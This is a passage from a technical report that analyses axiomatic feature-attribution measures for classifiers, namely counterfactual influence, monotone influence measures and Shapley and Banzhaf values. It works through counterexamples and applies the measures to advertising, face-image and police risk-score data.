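In the published version, Datta and colleagues assume a full table in their proofs and remark that the results extend to incomplete ones, though not always easily. The result that only an all-zero measure satisfies the four conditions does not extend. A counterexample is the rule that takes each pair of profiles differing only in feature i, multiplies the difference between their labels by the difference between the numbers of rows that have each of the two states, and adds up the products. This rule satisfies all four conditions. It gives zero on a full table, where all states of a feature are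 equally common, but it can give other values on an incomplete one. It is no use as a measure of influence, since its sign depends on which state happens to be more common in the data, so additivity still has to be dropped in practice.

### Why Shapley's games escape

A full table of yes-or-no features is a cooperative game, and on such games the Shapley value satisfies the dummy and additivity axioms without always being zero. It can do so because it violates state symmetry. The Shapley value measures what a player adds by joining, so it treats the player's two states, "absent" and "present", differently.

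For f = x₁ · x₂, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. Swapping the two states of x₁ turns the function into (1 − x₁) · x₂, and the Shapley value of x₁ becomes −1/2. This sign change is right for a game, where joining and leaving are opposites. Because male and female are not opposites in this sense, the influence of gender as a whole has no direction for a sign to indicate. Datta and colleagues point out that the effects of joining and leaving sum to zero, as their result requires of a measure that counts both.

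Additivity becomes usable again if we measure the influence of a single state, such as being recorded as female. The resulting measure is the average change in the label if every profile were given that state. At the bank that approves only women, "female" has an influence of 1/2 and "male" has an influence of −1/2. The signs are reversed at the other bank, so the two tables add to zero without forcing each number to be zero.

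### Counting the pairs

To measure the influence of a whole feature, Datta and colleagues replace additivity with an axiom called *disjoint union*. It applies to labels that are either 1 or 0, say approved or rejected. Write φᵢ(W, L) for the influence of feature i when W is the set of approved profiles and L the set of rejected ones. If L and L′ have no profile in common, then

φᵢ(W, L) + φᵢ(W, L′) = φᵢ(W, L ∪ L′),

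and the same holds when we split the approved profiles instead. If an auditor collects the rejected profiles in two batches and compares each batch with the same approved ones, the influences from the two comparisons must add up to the influence for all the data. Additivity combines two labellings of the same profiles, so opposite labels can cancel. Disjoint union combines different profiles, each of which keeps its label.

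With symmetry and dummy, this axiom leaves only one measure, up to a constant factor. Here it goes by the name *counterfactual influence*:

χᵢ = Σ over profiles a in the table, Σ over states b, of |v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a)|,

where (a₋ᵢ, b) is the profile a with the state of feature i changed to b. The second sum includes only those states for which the changed profile is also in the table. In words, go through the rows and count how often another row differs in feature i alone and has a different label. Dividing by the number of rows gives the average number of such partners for a randomly chosen row.

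To prove uniqueness, we apply disjoint union repeatedly until each table has one approved and one rejected profile. φᵢ for the whole table is the sum of its values on these pairs. If the two profiles in a pair differ in any feature other than i, then i is a dummy in that small table and gets 0. If they differ only in i, every such pair has the same influence by state symmetry, because renaming states turns any one of them into any other. By feature symmetry, this constant is the same for all features. So φᵢ is proportional to the number of mixed pairs that differ only in i. The formula counts each of these pairs twice, once from each profile.

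Datta and colleagues give a slightly longer proof. They group the profiles that agree on everything except i and prove by induction that a group with w approved and l rejected profiles contributes in proportion to w · l, the number of mixed pairs in the group.

The axioms fix the ratios between the influences of different features, but none of them corresponds to efficiency, so the influences don't have to add up to any total.

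Datta and colleagues note that, on a full table of yes-or-no features, the measure coincides with the Banzhaf index, the unaveraged form of the Banzhaf value. Apart from the double counting, this is true when switching a feature on never lowers the label. Otherwise the two can differ widely. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have exactly one of two loans. Taking out the first loan raises the label if the applicant lacks the second and lowers it if she has it, so the changes cancel and the Banzhaf value is 0. Counterfactual influence takes absolute differences, so both loans score 4, the highest possible score on four rows. Counterfactual influence is therefore better for finding out whether a feature matters at all, but it never shows whether the feature helped or hurt.

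The measure also ranks features sensibly for linear classifiers, which add up the features with fixed weights and approve anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. Datta and colleagues prove that if every feature ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and the data cover all combinations, a feature with a larger weight (ignoring its sign) never has a lower influence than one with a smaller weight.

Raising the weight of a feature can lower its influence. Suppose income is the only feature, and the bank approves anyone for whom w times income is at least 1. With w = 2, half of all incomes pass, and the influence is 2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.5. With w = 10, 90% pass, and the influence falls to 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18. The measure counts pairs with one approval and one rejection, which are most common when approvals and rejections are equally frequent. A bank that rejects very few people will therefore show low influence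 for every feature, even the one that determines who is rejected.

### One missing applicant

Return to the bank that approves applicants who have both a steady job (x₁ = 1) and a clean repayment record (x₂ = 1). The full table has four profiles:

| Job, record | Label | Label if only the job changes | Label if only the record changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | **1** | 0 |
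| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| (1, 1) | 1 | **0** | **0** |

The bold entries differ from the row's own label. Each column has two, so the job and the record both have an influence of 2.

Now suppose that nobody with a clean record and no steady job applied, so (0, 1) is missing. The only remaining pair that differs in the job alone is (0, 0) and (1, 0), and both applicants were rejected, so the job's influence drops to 0. The record still has the pair (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its influence stays at 2. The job now appears irrelevant, although the bank's rule has not changed.

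The 0 may be correct, because the three remaining rows also fit a bank that looks only at the record. That bank would have approved the missing applicant. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the baseline Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1/2, 1/2) for the first bank and (0, 1) for the second, and we cannot determine which pair is correct from the three rows alone.

This affects any method that works without queries. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for estimating a hidden model's Shapley values from a table of inputs and recorded predictions, in the hardest case without any known Shapley values to learn from. Such estimates may be good on average if most models are similar in some way. But when several models fit the table, the estimate depends on an assumption about which of them is more likely. Counterfactual influence requires no such assumption. It describes the table, and it describes the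 classifier only to the extent that the table contains the relevant pairs.

### An experiment with Google's adverts

Datta and colleagues tested the measure on three features that people could set on Google's advertising settings page: gender (male or female), age (18–24, 35–44 or 55–64) and language (English or Spanish). The tool AdFisher opened twelve new browsers at a time, gave each a random profile, and loaded the BBC News page ten times while recording the adverts. After 100 rounds, 1,200 simulated users had received 32,451 adverts, of which 763 were distinct. To reduce noise, the team kept only the 55 adverts that had appeared more than 100 times.

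The outcome for each of the 12 profiles is then a list of 55 numbers instead of a yes or no. Each number is the share of one advert's appearances that went to that profile. Datta and colleagues therefore replaced the difference between labels with a distance between lists, for which they had proved a similar uniqueness theorem. They chose *cosine distance*, which is 0 if two lists have the same proportions and 1 if the profiles had no adverts in common. The influences were 0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language, and they concluded that no feature strongly influenced the adverts overall.

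They also computed influences for each advert separately:

| Influence on a single advert | Gender | Age | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.07 | 0.0663 | 0.167 |
| Mean | 0.0324 | 0.0318 | 0.0330 |
| Median | 0.0299 | 0.0310 | 0.0291 |

The score of 0.167 belongs to the clearest case in the data, a Spanish-language advert that appeared only in browsers set to Spanish. Datta and colleagues don't explain how they scaled these scores, but we get 0.167 by averaging the difference in an advert's share over the six pairs of profiles that differ only in language. If only Spanish profiles receive the advert, the six differences add up to 1 and their average is 1/6, the highest possible score on this scale.

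The lower scores are harder to interpret because chance also produces differences between profiles, and these can't cancel when the measure takes absolute values. If an advert appeared 100 times and each appearance went to a random profile, its expected score on the same scale would be about 0.033, almost exactly the means in the table. The real adverts appeared more often, which lowers the expected score (to about 0.016 for 400 appearances), but one browser may receive the same advert repeatedly, which raises it. Datta and colleagues do not report a comparison with chance, and without one, a typical score of 0.03 is no evidence that Google's system used gender, age or language for that advert.

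Datta and colleagues call the results "illustrative rather than informative". They add that simulated users don't click on adverts, so the data contain only the adverts Google displayed, not how people respond to them.

A bigger limitation is that the team created all 12 profiles and recorded what Google's system returned for each, so they were querying the system even though they couldn't see inside it. The experiment shows that the measure can find an obvious influence in a full table, but it doesn't test the measure on data that somebody else collected.

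### The pairs that real data lack

In collected data, pairs of rows that differ in only one feature are rare. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and 20 yes-or-no features, each decided by an independent coin flip. Of its 499,500 pairs of rows, only about ten should differ in exactly one feature. That is about one pair for every two features, before we require the labels to differ. Real features are correlated, which makes similar rows more common, but many have far more than two values, which makes exact matches less common.

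*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) paired cases on opposite sides of the decision boundary in twenty public datasets and counted the features in which they differed. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features, and most pairs differed in more than five. Treating two numbers as equal when they were within 1% of each other raised the proportion, but it typically remained very low. A small proportion can still be a useful number of pairs. With 500 approved and 500 rejected applicants, 0.1% of the mixed pairs is 250. But the influences then depend on a few hundred unusually similar pairs, which may not be typical of the bank's decisions.

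According to Sliwinski and colleagues, later work found that the measure produces zeros on real data. Strobel's *An axiomatic approach to explain Computer generated decisions* (2018) adds that the problem is worst when there are many features or the data are sparse. When they introduce QII, Datta, Sen and Zick, two of whom had worked on the 2015 paper, criticise the measure for ignoring how common each profile is and for never considering changes to several features at once. The first criticism applies only to the basic version, since the 2015 paper also includes a weighted one.

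A zero from this measure can mean that changing the feature made no difference in any of 500 comparable pairs, or that there were no comparable pairs. An auditor could distinguish these cases by reporting the number of pairs next to each influence. In the three-row example, the auditor would report the job's influence as "0 out of 1 pair", so readers could see that the evidence is weak.

To get more pairs, Datta and colleagues suggest extending the measure to rows that differ in several features, which would use almost the whole table. But if an approved applicant is older, richer and less indebted than a rejected one, the pair alone doesn't show which of the three differences mattered, so the extended measure needs a rule for dividing the credit among them.

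## Which axioms fix the influence of features on a single data point?

Sliwinski and colleagues use six axioms to derive a rule for pairs of rows that differ in several features. The rule credits each feature in proportion to how much the two rows differ in it. If one approved applicant earns 3 units more than another and is 4 units older, income gets 3 parts of the credit and age gets 4.

The explained point x is a row of the dataset X, and every row y has a label c(y) of +1 or −1. The influence φ(x, X, c) is a vector with one number per feature. A positive number for feature i should mean that, for points similar to x, raising the feature makes x's label more likely. For example, if x is a rejected applicant, a positive influence for debt means that more debt makes rejection more likely.

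### The six axioms

- **Shift invariance:** φ(x + b, X + b) = φ(x, X) for any vector b. Adding ten years to everyone's age changes no influence.
- **Rotation and reflection faithfulness:** φ(Ax, AX) = A φ(x, X) for any rotation or reflection A. If we turn the whole cloud of data points, the influence vector turns with it.
- **Continuity:** φ is a continuous function of X, so a tiny change in the data never makes an influence jump.
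- **Flip invariance:** φ(x, X, −c) = φ(x, X, c). Swapping the two labels throughout the dataset changes no influence.
- **Monotonicity:** suppose we add a row y with yᵢ > xᵢ. Then φᵢ must not fall if y has the same label as x, and must not rise if y has the other label.
- **Random labels:** if fair coin flips decide the labels, E[φᵢ(x, X, c) | c(x)] = 0 for every feature i.

Sliwinski and colleagues regard the first four as basic and argue only for monotonicity and random labels. For monotonicity, they imagine someone who claims that a bank rejected a loan applicant for being old. Finding older applicants whom the bank also rejected should strengthen the claim, and finding older applicants whom it approved should weaken it. This reasoning makes sense only for features whose values have an order, such as income, education level or a yes-or-no answer, and not for profession or ethnicity.

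They add that monotonicity and flip invariance together imply the reverse for younger people, so that a younger approved applicant strengthens the claim and a younger rejected one weakens it. The conclusion is right, but it follows from reflection, which turns younger into older. Flip invariance only swaps the label names.

The name and wording of the random-labels axiom changed between versions of the paper. The first version, *A Characterization of Monotone Influence Measures for Data Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017), calls it "Random Labels" and averages over all labels, including that of x. The published version calls it "Non-Bias" and holds the label of x fixed, although the proof still uses the old name. The two wordings are equivalent for any measure that satisfies flip invariance, because the average is then the same whichever label x has. Sliwinski and colleagues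 consider the axiom "absolutely necessary", since a measure that fails it favours some features even when the labels are unrelated to the data.

### The formula and a small case

The measures that satisfy the axioms have the form

φ(x, X, c) = Σ over rows y other than x of (y − x) · α(‖y − x‖) · s(x, y),

where ‖y − x‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, s(x, y) is +1 if the two labels agree and −1 if they differ, and α is a non-negative function that sets the weight of a row according to its distance. Sliwinski and colleagues call these *monotone influence measures* (MIM). Each row with the same label as x contributes a vector towards itself, and each row with the other label contributes a vector away from itself.

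Suppose x = (0, 0) has label +, and the dataset also has a + row at (3, 4) and a − row at (0, 2). Each row is weighted by 1/d², where d is its distance from x. The + row is at distance 5, so it contributes (3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16). The − row is at distance 2, so it contributes −(0, 2)/4 = (0, −0.5). The influence is the sum, (0.12, −0.34), so raising the first feature should make + a little more likely and raising the second should make it less likely.

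### Why the axioms lead to this formula

**A new row can move the influence only along the line through x and that row.** Suppose that adding the + row at (3, 4) changed the influence by (1, 0). Rotate the axes so that one of the new features is proportional to x₂ − x₁. This difference is 4 − 3 = 1 for the new row and 0 for x, so by monotonicity the feature's influence must not fall. But a change of (1, 0) lowers it, because 0 − 1 = −1. Some rotation produces a similar contradiction unless the change points directly towards a new row with the same label as x, or directly away from a new row with the other label.

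If x is the only row, we can shift it to the origin, where no rotation changes the dataset. The influence must then also stay the same under every rotation, so it must be the zero vector.

In a dataset of two rows, x and y, shifts and rotations can turn the pair into any other pair with the same distance d and the same labels. The influence is therefore (y − x) · α₁(d) if the labels agree and (y − x) · α₂(d) if they differ, with α₁ ≥ 0 and α₂ ≤ 0. Flip invariance makes α₁ the same for two + rows as for two − rows, and α₂ the same whichever row is +.

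This is the only step of the proof that uses the random-labels axiom. If the label of x is fixed and a coin flip decides the label of y, the expected influence is (y − x) · [α₁(d) + α₂(d)]/2. The axiom requires this to be zero, so α₂ = −α₁. Therefore, a row with the same label as x and a row with the other label have equal and opposite weights if they are at the same distance from x.

The formula extends to larger datasets by induction on the number of rows. Suppose it holds for datasets with up to k rows, and take one with k + 1. Pick two rows y and z other than x. If we remove y, the formula holds for the remaining dataset. Adding y back can change the influence only by a multiple of y − x, so the influence lies on a line with that direction. Removing z instead shows that it also lies on a line with direction z − x. If the lines are not parallel, they meet at a single point, which is the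 sum in the formula. If all the rows lie on one line through x, we can move one of them slightly off it and use continuity.

The nudge requires at least two features, a condition that Sliwinski and colleagues don't state. With a single feature, all rows lie on one line, and other measures, such as the cube of the MIM value, also satisfy the axioms.

### A bank that approves everyone

Without the random-labels axiom, α₁ and α₂ could be chosen separately. For instance, one could set α₁ to zero and count only the rows whose label differs from that of x. The axiom rules this out.

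Suppose a bank approves everyone, so income has no effect on its decisions. Its table has three applicants who differ only in income, with incomes of 1, 2 and 3. With weight 1/d², the influence of income is 1/1 + 2/4 = 1.5 for the poorest applicant and −1.5 for the richest, because the vector points from each of them towards the rest of the data. Interpreted as intended, these values would wrongly imply that more income makes approval more likely for the poorest applicant and less likely for the richest.

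MIM therefore violates the dummy axiom for datasets, which requires income to have zero influence here because all the labels are the same. In a two-row table, the random-labels axiom makes this violation unavoidable, because if a neighbour with the same label contributes nothing, a neighbour with the other label must also contribute nothing.

### Rotating age into income

The proof relies mostly on rotation faithfulness, which is the hardest of the six axioms to accept for ordinary tables. It treats a mixture such as 0.8 times age plus 0.6 times income as a feature like any other. Rotations are natural for positions in physical space, where no direction is special, but the columns in a bank's table are special because they are what the bank records.

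Mixing columns also makes the results depend on units. Suppose we explain an approved applicant using two other applicants. One was also approved, earns £10,000 more and is two years older. The other was rejected, earns £20,000 more and is the same age. With income in units of £10,000, age in years and weight 1/d², the influence of income is 1/5 − 2/4 = −0.3. If we record age in decades instead, it becomes 1/1.04 − 2/4 = +0.46, so changing the units for age changes the sign of income's influence. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients don't have this problem.

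Dividing every column by its standard deviation would make the units irrelevant. But adding a row would then rescale every column and so change the contribution of every other row, and the theorem would no longer apply.

Dropping the rotation and continuity axioms allows a much simpler measure. For each feature, it adds 1 for every row that has the same label as x and a higher value, or a different label and a lower value, and subtracts 1 in the opposite cases. This count satisfies the other axioms, including random labels, and doesn't depend on the features' units. In the small case above, it gives (1, 0).

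The formal statement of the rotation axiom also needs a correction. Sliwinski and colleagues allow any matrix A with determinant 1 or −1, including one that doubles every income and halves every age. Then α would have to be constant, and the most distant rows would contribute the longest vectors. The proof uses only matrices that preserve distances (*orthogonal* matrices), so the axiom should be limited to those. Sliwinski and colleagues also write that their analysis works for other distances, but rotations generally change these, so a different distance would need a different axiom.

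### How much should a distant row count?

The axioms leave α open. They don't even require nearby rows to count more than distant ones. To guide the choice, Sliwinski and colleagues show that MIM solves an optimisation problem. They look for the direction φ that maximises

Σ over y of α₀(‖y − x‖) · s(x, y) · cos(y − x, φ).

The cosine is 1 if φ points directly at y, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if φ points directly away from it. A good direction therefore points towards the same-label rows and away from the others, and α₀ sets the weight of each row. If φ has length 1, each cosine is the dot product of φ with the unit vector towards y. The sum is then the dot product of φ with one fixed vector, and it's largest when φ points along that vector, which is the MIM vector with α(d) = α₀(d)/d.

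On this reading, a constant α gives a row more importance the further away it is, α = 1/d gives all rows equal importance, and α = 1/d² gives each row an importance of 1/d. Sliwinski and colleagues chose 1/d² for their experiments. The result makes the options easier to compare, but someone who doesn't know which α to choose probably won't know which α₀ to choose either.

They set the length of φ to the maximum of the sum and suggest reading it as confidence in the direction. In the small case the length is 0.36, but it would be 0.70 if both contributions pointed the same way. I would be careful with this reading, because duplicating all the other rows doubles the length without adding information, and at the bank that approves everyone, the poorest and richest applicants get the longest vectors.

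The weight 1/d² also conflicts with the continuity axiom. A row at distance d contributes a vector of length 1/d, which grows without limit as the row approaches x. In the small case, a + row at (0.01, 0) would add (100, 0) to the influence, far outweighing the other rows. Moving it to (−0.01, 0) would change its contribution to (−100, 0), and placing it exactly on x would reduce its contribution to zero. The theorem as printed allows any non-negative α, but full continuity requires α to be continuous and d · α(d) to approach zero as d does. The weight 1/(1 + d²) meets this condition. One can instead keep 1/d² and restrict the axiom and the theorem to datasets in which no other row coincides with x. The formula then satisfies the restricted axiom, but a near-duplicate of x can still dominate the explanation.

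### Fitting a line, or measuring a slope

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs near x. Its usual form converts inputs into a binary representation, which breaks the first four axioms. Sliwinski and colleagues therefore compare MIM with a simplified version, in which φ acts as a linear classifier that gives y the label of x if φ · y ≥ φ · x. This version chooses the φ that minimizes the weighted squared error.

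The two criteria can disagree. In the small case, the MIM vector (0.12, −0.34) gives the row at (3, 4) a score of 0.36 − 1.36 = −1, so as a classifier it would wrongly label that row −, misclassifying one of only two neighbours. The vector (1, −0.5) classifies both rows correctly, but so do infinitely many others. A weakness of the LIME criterion is therefore that, unlike MIM, it doesn't determine the ratio between the two influences.

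Baehrens and colleagues (2010) proposed another method for labelled data, which Sliwinski and colleagues call the *Parzen measure*, after a standard technique for estimating densities. It estimates the probability of the label + at any point as the weighted share of rows labelled +, with weights that follow a bell curve centred on the point. The influence is the slope of this estimate at x. Sliwinski and colleagues write that the measure satisfies the first four axioms. But as defined, its sign reverses when all labels flip, so it satisfies flip invariance only if we replace the probability of + with the probability of x's own label.

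The Parzen measure violates monotonicity, which requires that adding a same-label row above x never lower the influence. Let x be a + row at 0 on a single feature, with a − row at −1 and a bell curve of width 1. The slope of the estimated probability at x is 0.235. If we add another + row at 0.1, the slope falls to 0.188, because having more + rows around x makes the estimated probability higher and flatter.

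This seems reasonable to me, because a small change in income matters less in a neighbourhood where nearly everyone gets approved. MIM with weight 1/d² goes from 1 to 11 when we add the same row, because it adds up evidence about the direction of an effect instead of estimating its size. Yet Sliwinski and colleagues intend the size of the number to express the strength of the effect, and a slope does that better.

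The Parzen measure breaks the random-labels axiom for a similar reason. With only two rows, the slope is zero if the labels agree and points away from the other row if they differ. If coin flips set the labels, the average slope therefore also points away from the other row instead of being zero. The measure breaks the axiom because it assigns zero influence when all labels are the same, which is the right answer for the bank that approves everyone.

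### Happy and sad faces

Sliwinski and colleagues tested MIM on 12,156 greyscale photographs of faces, half of them happy and half sad. Each picture has 48 × 48 pixels, or 2,304 features. No two pictures differ in only one pixel, so counterfactual influence is zero for every feature, whereas MIM returns an influence for each pixel in four to five seconds.

For one happy face, the MIM vector associated happiness with a bright mouth with dark corners, bright eyebrows, a bright face and a dark background. Changing the picture in the direction of the vector made the person seem to smile more widely and open their mouth slightly. The Parzen measure gave a similar result but favoured dark eyes, and the researchers' version of LIME gave a more jagged result.

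All three methods failed on a second picture, of a tilted face. Sliwinski and colleagues suggest that the dataset has too few similar pictures, since 12,156 examples are very few for 2,304 features with 256 shades each.

Another explanation is that the vectors depend little on the individual picture. With thousands of features, the distances from one picture to all the others are often similar, which makes the weights 1/d² nearly equal. Because the two labels are equally common, x then almost cancels out of the formula, leaving roughly the average happy face minus the average sad face, whichever happy face we explain. This difference would look convincing on an upright face and meaningless on a tilted one. The explanation also fits what Sliwinski and colleagues report in the full version of the paper, that the vectors for happy and sad faces tend to be similar but inverted. Comparing the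 vectors for many different happy faces would show whether this explanation is right.

The evidence is also limited. The full version shows ten more faces, but the researchers judged all the results by eye and did not measure whether the explanations were correct.

For models that can be queried, Sliwinski and colleagues propose adding artificial rows around x before computing MIM. If these rows were placed in pairs on opposite sides of x, at equal distances, two rows with the same label would cancel, so the artificial rows would add no influence at a bank that approves everyone. Strobel describes MIM without queries as "more generic, albeit less powerful" than methods designed for a particular kind of model.

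### From labels to values: the link with Banzhaf

The axioms apply only to data with two labels. For numerical outputs, Sliwinski and colleagues replace the sign s(x, y) with the difference c(y) − c(x), so that φ points towards higher values. Rows with the same value as x then contribute nothing, whereas they count fully in the original formula. This is therefore a different measure, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

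It does have an interesting connection to cooperative games. Let the dataset contain one row for every set of players, with the value v(S) as its label, and let the weight be 1 divided by the number of players in which two sets differ. For a player i outside S, the influence at S is

φᵢ(S) = Σ over sets T that contain i of [v(T) − v(S)] / (number of players in which S and T differ).

The term for T = S ∪ {i} is the marginal contribution of i to S. The other terms compare S with sets that also differ from it in other players, and these terms have smaller weights. The sum of φᵢ(S) over all sets S without i is (2ⁿ − 1)/n times the sum of i's marginal contributions. This sum is a fixed multiple of the Banzhaf value, so the two rank the players in the same order.

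For the bank that requires both a steady job and a clean record, the total for the job is 1.5. Of this, 1 comes from comparing "record alone" with "both", and 0.5 from comparing "neither" with "both". The Banzhaf value is 1/2, so the factor is 3. (The full version states a factor of 6 for two players because it divides the Banzhaf sum by 2ⁿ instead of the usual 2ⁿ⁻¹.)

If S is the empty set, the influence of i is the sum of v(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i, so each member of a set receives an equal share of its value. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii had derived the same formula in 2017 from axioms for sharing costs when only some sets have known costs. Sliwinski and colleagues see this as a strong sign that their method is general. The Banzhaf result is less relevant to their original problem because it needs a complete table and sums explanations over half of its rows.

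All these measures give one number per feature, so they can't report a joint effect. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives the example of a film review containing the words "not a bad movie". LIME gives both "not" and "bad" a strongly negative influence, yet the review becomes negative if either word is removed. Patel and colleagues measure the joint effect of features i and j by v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T), averaged over all sets T of other features. In the bank example, the job and the record have a joint effect of 1. This *Banzhaf interaction index* also extends to larger sets of features, and they prove that it is the only index that satisfies four axioms, including a version of monotonicity. To compute it, they again query the model and choose a baseline.

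### Risk scores in Chicago

Sliwinski and colleagues call their second dataset a recidivism dataset, but its scores concern something else. The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List rates how likely a person is to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender, on a scale from 0 to 500. The analysis uses 398,684 records with 14 features, of which the police algorithm uses eight. The full version gives the influences for two people, both aged 18. Some of them are as follows, with an asterisk for features that the algorithm doesn't use:

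| Feature | Value, score 346 | Influence | Value, score 448 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 | −66.35 | 18 | −52.30 |
| Arrests for violent offences | 0 | −0.21 | 5 | 133.28 |
| Gang affiliation | No | −3.21 | Yes | 22.97 |
| Drug arrest in past 10 years* | Yes | 21.97 | No | −6.31 |
| Female* | No | −6.37 | No | −6.40 |
| Race* | Own race | 38.55 | Own race | 25.05 |
| Latest contact with police* | 2016 | 45.32 | 2016 | 46.20 |

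The strong negative influence of age agrees with an analysis by Asher and Arthur in the *New York Times* (2017). The researchers also adapted the Parzen measure in a similar way. Across more than 8,000 randomly chosen people, the average cosine similarity between its vectors and those from MIM was at least 0.94.

Race has a large influence in both cases, although the algorithm doesn't use it. Sliwinski and colleagues attribute this to race's correlation with features the algorithm does use, and they acknowledge that only queries could show whether race is an input.

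The formula may also be responsible. Race has no natural order, so the researchers coded it as 1 for people of the same race as the person being explained and 0 for others. People of the same race then differ from her by 0 in this feature and contribute nothing. People of other races differ by −1, so each of them makes a positive contribution if their score is lower than hers. A person with a high score will therefore tend to get a positive influence for race even if scores are distributed identically in every race, because the formula doesn't compare her score with the scores of people of her own race.

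The same happens with any yes-or-no feature. For somebody with a high score, "yes" tends to get a positive influence and "no" a negative one, whether or not the feature is related to the score. The full results for these two people contain twelve such entries, counting race, and all twelve have the predicted sign. Some of these features surely affect the score, so the signs alone don't show how large the distortion is. Shuffling the scores among all the other people and recomputing the influences would show how much of the 38.55 for race remains when the scores are unrelated to race.

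## What does a random-labels requirement test, and which measures pass?

A three-row table is enough to show how differently attribution rules behave when labels are random. The rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) have label +, and the row (−1, −1) has label −. We write + as 1 and − as −1, and explain the point (0, 0). The calculations on this table and the conclusions from them are this report's own.

### One table, four answers

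MIM with weight 1/d² gives (1, 1). The row (1, 1) has the same label as the explained point and is at squared distance 2 from it, so it contributes (1, 1)/2. The row (−1, −1) has the other label, so its contribution points away from that row and is also (1, 1)/2.

Counterfactual influence gives (0, 0), because no two rows differ in one feature only.

Conditional Shapley can use the labels in place of a model's outputs. The average label is 1/3. No other row has x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0, so whichever feature is added first raises the value from 1/3 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of (1/3, 1/3).

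Baseline Shapley needs a model. One model that fits all three labels returns +1 if x₁ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. With (−1, −1) as the baseline, the output rises by 2, and the whole increase is attributed to x₁, giving (2, 0). A model that uses x₂ in the same way fits the labels equally well and gives (0, 2), and one that returns +1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise gives (1, 1).

Now (0, 0) keeps its + label, and a fair coin flip sets each of the other labels, which gives four equally likely labelings. The last column assumes that training always produces a model that fits the labels and uses only x₁.

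| Labels of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | MIM | Counterfactual influence | Conditional Shapley | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + and − | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) | (2, 0) |
| − and + | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) | (0, 0) |
| + and + | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| − and − | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) | (2, 0) |
| **Average** | **(0, 0)** | **(0, 0)** | **(1/3, 1/3)** | **(1, 0)** |

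MIM averages zero, as the axiom requires. Counterfactual influence also averages zero, but only because it is zero every time. Both Shapley versions fail.

### Efficiency rules out an average of zero

Conditional Shapley fails because it satisfies efficiency, which means that its attributions add up to the explained point's label minus the average label. Suppose there are m distinct points, the explained point's label is fixed at 1, and the other labels are set by fair coin flips. The expected average label is then 1/m, so the attributions have an expected total of 1 − 1/m, or 2/3 in the example. Since this total isn't zero, the attributions can't all have an expected value of zero.

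The argument applies to any efficient rule that compares the explained point's label with a weighted average of the labels in the table, because it doesn't use Shapley's formula. If the explained point has weight w in that average, the expected total is 1 − w. This is zero only if w = 1, but then the rule compares the point's label with itself and there is nothing to explain.

The conflict disappears if the explained point's own label is also random. In the example, each feature's conditional Shapley value is

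φᵢ = (1/3) · c(0, 0) − (1/6) · c(1, 1) − (1/6) · c(−1, −1),

where c is the label. Every label has an expected value of zero, so φᵢ does too. The same holds in any table because conditional Shapley is linear in the labels. Its attributions average (1/3, 1/3) when (0, 0) has label + and (−1/3, −1/3) when it has label −, and the two cancel.

Conditional Shapley therefore satisfies the axiom as Sliwinski and colleagues first worded it, with every label random, but fails the published wording, which holds the explained point's label fixed. The results differ because conditional Shapley violates flip invariance. The first wording is very weak on its own, since a rule that always attributes the explained point's label to the first column of the table, whatever that column contains, also averages zero.

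### Measures that are never negative

A measure that is never negative satisfies the axiom only if it is zero everywhere. A table with m rows has finitely many labellings, all equally likely, and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero.

Counterfactual influence satisfied the axiom above because the table had no usable pairs. If we add a row at (1, 0), it forms a pair with (0, 0) that differs only in x₁, and coin flips give the two rows different labels half the time. The expected influence of x₁ is then positive, so the measure fails the axiom.

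Taking absolute values has the same effect on a measure that passes. The absolute MIM values in the table average (1/2, 1/2). This matters because people often rank features by the size of their attributions and ignore the signs.

We can also infer little about a single dataset from an average of zero. MIM gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in half of the random labellings, and no labelling of these rows gives a longer vector. Random data produces a short vector, as Sliwinski and colleagues expect, only relative to the longest possible one. With 100 other rows at distance 1, random labels typically produce a vector of length about 10, whereas rows that all agree on one direction produce a vector of length 100.

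### An unfair coin

The axiom covers only fair coins, but banks rarely approve exactly half of their applicants. Suppose a bank approves 90% of applicants by lottery, regardless of their features. MIM can still give income a large positive influence on average. Take an approved applicant with an income of 1 and two others with incomes of 2 and 3. If both others are approved, income has an influence of 1.5, as at the bank that approves everyone. Under the lottery, each of the two contributes its full amount with probability 0.9 and the negative of that amount with probability 0.1, so the expected influence is 0.8 · 1.5 = 1.2.

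If the axiom is repaired by requiring an expected influence of zero for coins of any bias, only the measure that is always zero satisfies all six axioms. In the two-row step of the proof, if the neighbour has the same label with probability p, the expected influence is a multiple of p·α₁ + (1 − p)·α₂, where α₁ and α₂ are the weights for equal and different labels. This is zero for every p only if α₁ and α₂ are both zero, and the induction in the proof extends the result to larger tables.

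One can instead give up monotonicity. One such measure takes each neighbour's difference from the average of the neighbours, rather than from the explained point, and adds up these differences, with a plus sign for neighbours that share the explained point's label and a minus sign for the others. In the three-point table this gives (2, 2). At the lottery bank it averages zero for any approval rate, and at the bank that approves everyone it is exactly zero. But adding an approved applicant who earns more than the explained one, and less than the other neighbours on average, can lower the influence of income. Someone who mainly wants to avoid finding influence in noise might well accept that, because monotonicity measured from the explained point causes the trouble with unequal labels.

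### A model that has memorised noise

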